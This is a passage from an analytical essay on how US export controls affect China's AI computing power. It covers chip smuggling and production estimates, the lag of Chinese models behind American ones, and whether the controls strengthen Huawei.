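But SMIC can't make processors as good as Nvidia's. The United States and its allies keep China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. SMIC therefore fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC can fit in slightly more by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower, costs more and ruins more chips.

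If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output in 2028 would be about a million H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case in which China makes 18 times as much HBM in 2030 as in 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

These comparisons count only arithmetic, which somewhat understates how well Huawei's chips run finished models. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so customers get less out of each chip than its specifications suggest. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, although they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

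### China's total beside America's

The estimates can now go side by side. Most describe the end of 2025, because nobody has published an equally detailed count for 2026.

| Computing power | Middle estimate in H100-equivalents | Range | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Through 2025 |
| Lawful imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 million | Not published | Through 2025 |
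| Total inside China | 1.9 million | 1.5 to 2.8 million | Through 2025 |
| Rented from foreign cloud companies | None | 670,000 to 9 million | Around the end of 2025 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Not published | November 2026 |
| Huawei's output | 880,000 | Up to about 1.4 million | During 2026 |
| Total inside the United States | 14 million | 11 to 16 million | Through 2025 |

The figure for lawful and domestic chips follows from Epoch AI's remark that the nearly 300,000 allegedly smuggled equaled about a quarter of that figure. The range for the total inside China is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling.

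The table's figure for the United States is 72 per cent of a world total of about 20 million, because Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there. Published world totals range from more than 15 million, given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* in January 2026, to about 22 million, implied by its smuggling report. Epoch AI puts China's share at about 10 per cent, so the United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China.

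The online post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the rental range by subtracting what American laboratories rent from the capacity of American cloud companies. At the bottom of the range, Chinese companies rent about a third as much computing power as they have at home. At the top, they rent several times as much as they have at home, which seems implausible, but public data can't rule it out.

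ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a different total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including some access to Western clouds. A colleague estimated that the work China's AI companies seem to be doing would need 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but he published his estimate a day after the first and said his method involved a good deal of guesswork.

Converting chips into H100 equivalents adds some error. Epoch AI's smuggling report converts chips by their 8-bit speed, which makes a B300 worth about 2.3 H100s. Its Huawei report uses TPP, which makes the same chip worth about 3.5. The choice of method affects American totals more, since Americans own most of the newest chips. Secrecy can also make China's computing power look smaller than it is. When Federal Reserve (2026) staff compared the two countries' computing clusters, they warned that their Chinese figures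 covered only verified systems and should be treated as lower bounds.

Even so, these errors could close the gap only if rental is near the top of its range. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is close to the middle estimate for all of China.

It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the controls. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and the other destinations affected by the controls had been bringing in 20 to 25 per cent of its data center revenue. If China had obtained a fifth of the world's computing power through 2025, it would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents. That is twice the middle estimate of what it has, and more than the 2.8 million in the table's high case, in which smuggling was more than twice as large as Epoch AI thinks likely. So the controls may well have reduced China's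 stock even though they failed to stop smuggling. But China might not have kept up that share as American companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the Chinese government itself has turned chips away since 2025.

### What 100,000 smuggled chips could do

Totals don't show whether smuggling matters for training a frontier model. For that, take 100,000 H100s in one place, running at 40 per cent utilization for 90 days:

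100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 15 times the estimate for GPT-4 and three times the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. It is also at the top of Barnett's range for how many GPUs a frontier model needs. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 is more than six times what this would require.

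A developer would have to bring the chips together for one huge training run, though, and much of the smuggling trade is in small lots. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Scattered chips, like chips rented from many separate operators, are of little use for such a run. Diversion on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case is therefore more worrying than the sale of the same number of chips by hundreds of small dealers, if most of the servers went to one customer.

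A cluster of 100,000 H100s is also less unusual than it was. Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee, set the record at that size in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of today's largest site, Colossus 2. Horinger's computers use about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an H100 server uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. China can build large clusters from its own chips, but they use more electricity for the same computing power.

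### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models are behind American ones, as we would expect if China has a seventh of the computing power. Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one index of ability, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open models lagged closed ones by only about three months. The two figures measure different things, since some of the best open models in those years were American and Chinese companies don't publish all of theirs.

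The gap also depends on the task, so an average over many tests can make a model look a few months behind even if it fails completely at the hardest work. In the British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model scored 32 per cent at exploiting known flaws in a piece of browser software, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. The most severe attack on that test lets the attacker run any code. The strongest closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single set of 41 tasks, so it could easily be somewhat higher or lower. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

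It is tempting to read a small lag as proof that the controls failed. But the lag is a poor measure of them, because computing power and methods both improve so fast that even a large handicap costs little time. Suppose a developer has a fraction of its rival's computing power, and that both have equally good methods. The time it needs to catch up with where the rival is today is roughly:

Lag in years = ln(rival's advantage in computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth in computing power × yearly gain in efficiency)

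The stock of Nvidia chips has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The formula then gives:

| Rival's advantage | Lag if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Lag if efficiency improves 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 7 times | 12 months | 4.7 months |

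The seven-month average falls between the two results in the bottom row. That may be a coincidence, since developers rather than countries train models, and no one knows how much of its stock each developer uses for training. The top row matters more for judging the controls. If the controls halved China's computing power, they would have added only about two to four months to the lag. The gap has varied by ten months since 2023, so nobody could detect an effect that small from the gap alone.

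To keep up, Chinese developers have also distilled American models, rented chips abroad, and used large stocks of Nvidia chips bought before the rules tightened. A small lag could mean that these substitutes worked and that there would have been no lag without the controls.

A large lag wouldn't show that the controls had worked either, because it could have other causes, such as Chinese companies having less money. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. They might have trailed by the same seven months even if they could have bought any chip they wanted. To measure the effect of the controls, one would have to know what would have happened over the same four years without them, which nobody can observe.

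### What Chinese companies say about shortages

Chinese developers may know better than outsiders what limits them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been the obstacle. In the technical report for its V3.2 model, released in late 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation.

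DeepSeek's attempts to switch to Chinese chips also suggest a real shortage. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek had more success with V4, which it released in preview in April 2026. Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei didn't say which one used its chips. The first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words, takes far more computing power than the fine-tuning that follows.

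Chinese chip makers are more optimistic. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* that there was "no need to worry" about the American restrictions because clusters of Huawei chips could match foreign ones. TechCentral reports his claim alongside the billions that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have spent stockpiling Nvidia chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a similar claim from August 2025, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions.

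Companies' purchases are better evidence than their statements. Huawei has reason to overstate how good its chips are, because it wants customers to trust them and gains if Washington concludes that the controls are pointless. Model developers have reason to exaggerate a chip shortage, because it excuses a weaker model and makes a cheap one look more impressive. Chinese developers have kept paying dealers' markups for smuggled Nvidia chips, which would make little sense if Huawei's were as good and as easy to get.

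### Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for years that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. If Alibaba can't buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei, which funds Huawei's research and leads thousands of engineers to learn its software. The United States would then slow China down for a few years but end up with a stronger rival.

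There is some evidence that the controls are speeding up China's drive to make its own chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024 and about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train them. Epoch AI, which is otherwise skeptical about Huawei, thinks a cycle like the one behind CUDA is possible, in which developers short of computing power have to push their chips hard and find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei then fixes. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials approved H200 exports partly because they had come to think that selling good but older chips would slow China's drive for independence.

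One reply is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. The Institute for Progress argues that the controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale, so Nvidia's absence doesn't win Huawei many sales it could fill. The figures on memory support this, since more orders from companies like Alibaba don't increase the supply of HBM. Much of Huawei's growth in 2025 also came from foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire also concludes that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

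Another reply is that Beijing protects its chip makers whatever Washington does. The Institute for Progress reports that in 2025, after the United States had allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are a later example. If the Chinese government reserves part of the market for Huawei anyway, American sales can't take that part from Huawei.

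This reply is weaker than it appears, because Beijing's policy may be a result of the controls. A government that has seen its companies lose access to one chip after another has good reason to want its own supply, even when the US offers to resume sales. China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls didn't create its ambition to supply its own chips, but they probably made it more urgent and made Chinese companies more willing to go along. Selling the H200 in 2026 could have tested whether American chips reduce demand for Chinese ones, but Beijing's import limits prevented the test.

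The two sides also tend to think about different time periods. Through 2028, a shortage of memory and advanced machines limits Huawei more than a shortage of customers, so selling China more Nvidia chips would mostly give it more computing power. Over ten or fifteen years, the extra money and experience Huawei would gain from having more customers could matter a great deal. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced processes, and expects its first Ascend chip built this way in 2030. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made versions of the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

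The case for restricting chips depends heavily on the separate controls on equipment and memory. Huawei can't replace the Nvidia chips withheld from China as long as those controls hold, but it will be able to if Chinese firms learn to make the equipment and memory themselves or keep smuggling in enough of both.
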